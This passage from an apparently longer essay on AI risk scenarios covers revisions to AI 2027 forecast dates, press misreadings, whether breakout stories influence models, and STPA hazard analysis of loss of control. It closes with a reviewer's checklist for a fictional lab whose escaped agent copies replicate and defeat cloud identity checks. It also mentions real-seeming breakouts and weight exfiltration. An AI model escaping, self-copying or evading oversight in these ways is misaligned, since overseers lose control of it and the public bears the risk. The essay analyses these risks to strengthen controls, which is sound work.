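|---|---|---|
| January 2024, first draft begins | 2027 | 2038 |
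| April 2025, publication | 2028 | 2031 |
| July and August 2025 | End of 2029 | 2033 |
| January 2026 | End of 2030 | Start of 2035 |

Lifland attributes the July 2025 change partly to corrections to the model, so the criticism probably had some effect. In April 2026, AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* then moved Kokotajlo's median date for fully automated coding earlier, from late 2029 to mid-2028. A response plan that depends on the exact year is a bad one, because careful forecasters have moved their dates by more than a year in each direction within about a year.

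### What the stories do to readers and models

Almost a million people visited the *AI 2027* website within weeks, and Vice President JD Vance read the scenario, according to Axios. The physicist who criticised its model reports seeing people base life decisions on it.

Some coverage was alarming and muddled. The Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity* contrasts a new forecast of the early 2030s for autonomous coding with the old date of 2027. Comparing the two dates exaggerates the change, because only the old one was the single most likely year. The AI Futures Project complained of similar comparisons in several other newspapers.

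The evidence that readers misunderstood the date is much stronger than the evidence that the story left the public with a lasting fear of AI. Its authors had predicted that AI would become much more prominent in public opinion, but in 2026 the survey they used to check this showed no rise. Lifland thinks many readers came away with a better idea of how soon powerful AI could arrive, though he is not neutral. A misunderstood date is also easier to prevent than lasting fear, and leaving the year out of the title would help.

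The other worry is that an AI model might learn to escape and deceive people if the text it is trained on is full of AIs that do. The plot of Gwern's story depends on this idea.

The agents of July 2026 were misled by a paper about their own test, which is slight evidence that stories can influence how AIs behave. But the paper was research rather than fiction, and the agents read it while working rather than in training. The habits that OpenAI's training had rewarded are a simpler explanation for the best-documented breakout than stories are.

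To test whether breakout stories affect a model's behavior, a developer could train two copies of the model on the same text, add the stories for only one, and compare how often each oversteps its limits. A result from a small model might not hold for a large one. Until a developer has such a result for its own models, giving up scenarios altogether would be a large sacrifice to avoid an effect of unknown size. Developers can take smaller precautions, such as filtering the stories out of training data, and Larkfield can keep its own scenario off the public web. A document that lists who reads which logs, and when nobody reads them, would help a human intruder as much as an AI agent.

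### Hazard analysis without a story

Safety engineers have a method that avoids storytelling. System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) starts from the idea that accidents happen when people or machines lose control of a process, even if no part has broken. Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues (2025), in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*, adapt it to AI. An analyst works through four steps:

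1. List the losses to prevent, and the hazards, which are states of the system that could lead to them.
2. Draw the control structure, showing who controls what, by which actions, and what information comes back.
3. For every control action, list the ways in which it could be unsafe.
4. Work out what could cause each unsafe action, and write requirements to prevent it.

*From Silos to Systems* (2024) describes an unsafe control action in five parts: the controller, the action, how it goes wrong, the circumstances and the hazard. An example for Larkfield would be "The on-call engineer stops the test too late, after agents have reached outside systems, so they keep acting where Larkfield can't see them." The analyst then considers the other ways the same action could go wrong.

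| How the order to stop goes wrong | At Larkfield |
|---|---|
| Nobody gives it | The engineer sees the alert and lets the test run |
| Giving it does harm | The sudden stop warns copies elsewhere before cloud companies are ready to act |
| It comes too late | Larkfield stops the test on 17 March, nine days after the weights left |
| It ends too soon | Staff restart testing before they have found every flaw |

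Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, applied STPA and two related methods to an imaginary AI lab a month before the attack on Hugging Face. One unsafe control action they list is ordering an AI's shutdown only after it has done harm. The causes they give include a slow decision procedure and a warning that is delayed or lost on its way to the person in charge. Both problems occurred at OpenAI. Items this general would match many incidents, so they have little value as predictions. Still, a lab that had worked through the list would have had to write down who may stop a test.

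The related methods revealed other gaps. Carlucci and colleagues found nobody named in developers' published safety documents as responsible for pausing or restricting a model, though one role could expand its use. They also suggest that a reviewer who reads an agent's explanation alongside its code will tend to confirm the explanation instead of checking the code independently. Larkfield's second employee similarly relied on a colleague's approval instead of making an independent check.

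A storyteller easily misses such things, because one failure is enough to move a plot along. Once the engineer has ignored the alert, the writer has no reason to ask what would have happened if Larkfield had restarted the test too early, but STPA requires the writer to ask.

STPA is much worse at analyzing timing. It can identify an order that comes too late, but it can't determine the deadline. Larkfield's deadline of about 6 April came from the growth calculation, and the calendar showed that it would lose four days because of Good Friday. STPA doesn't give probabilities either, and Carlucci and colleagues decline to rank their hazards because the necessary data aren't public. Barrett and colleagues cover only a simple control system and leave systems with several AI agents for later work, so their version doesn't yet fit an event like the July attack.

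The method also relies on the author's judgement, since two analysts would draw different diagrams of the same lab. It works best before the writing starts. A planner can list the unsafe actions, choose the three or four that would matter most, and then write scenarios to find out how much time each leaves.

### A reviewer's checklist

The following passage comes from a bad draft of a later Larkfield entry, in a version where nobody has removed any copies:

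> On Monday 3 May 2027, cloud companies begin checking the identity of everyone who rents chips. The agent, now running as 75 copies, learns to defeat the checks overnight. By Friday there are 5,000 copies. Governments have still not reacted. Investigators find no trace of the agent in most countries, which shows how well it hides. Only a ban on renting chips could have prevented this.

| Question for the reviewer | What the passage shows | Repair |
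|---|---|---|
| How many things have to happen? | Five. At even odds each, the chance of all five is 3 percent. | Don't present it as a forecast; cut any step that no decision depends on |
| Does an ability appear just when the agent needs it? | Yes, overnight | Put the ability on the assumption sheet, or let the checks work |
| Do the numbers agree with the rest of the scenario? | No. The copies double every 16 hours, not every nine days, and would need 160,000 chips. | Recalculate, or explain where the chips come from |
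| Do responders act on what they know? | The cloud companies do, but governments do nothing | Name an agency and say what it tries |
| What would show that this is wrong? | Nothing, since finding no trace counts as proof | Name a sign that should appear by a certain date |
| Does the advice work on another path? | A ban on renting chips does nothing if the weights stay at Larkfield | Test the advice against that case before recommending it |
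| Which control action is missing? | Nobody suspends an account | Say who can, and what would make them do it too late |

The repaired version below gives the responders something to do, and they can find out that they were wrong. It isn't necessarily more probable, because it also contains many details.

> On Monday 3 May 2027, three large cloud companies begin checking the identity of everyone who rents chips. Investigators estimate that 75 copies of the agent are running. By Friday the checks have exposed 40, and the companies have suspended those accounts. The cyber agency thinks the rest are renting from smaller firms that make no checks, and asks those firms which customers have joined since 8 March. It expects to find at least ten more copies by the end of May. If it finds none, it will revise its estimate and look elsewhere.
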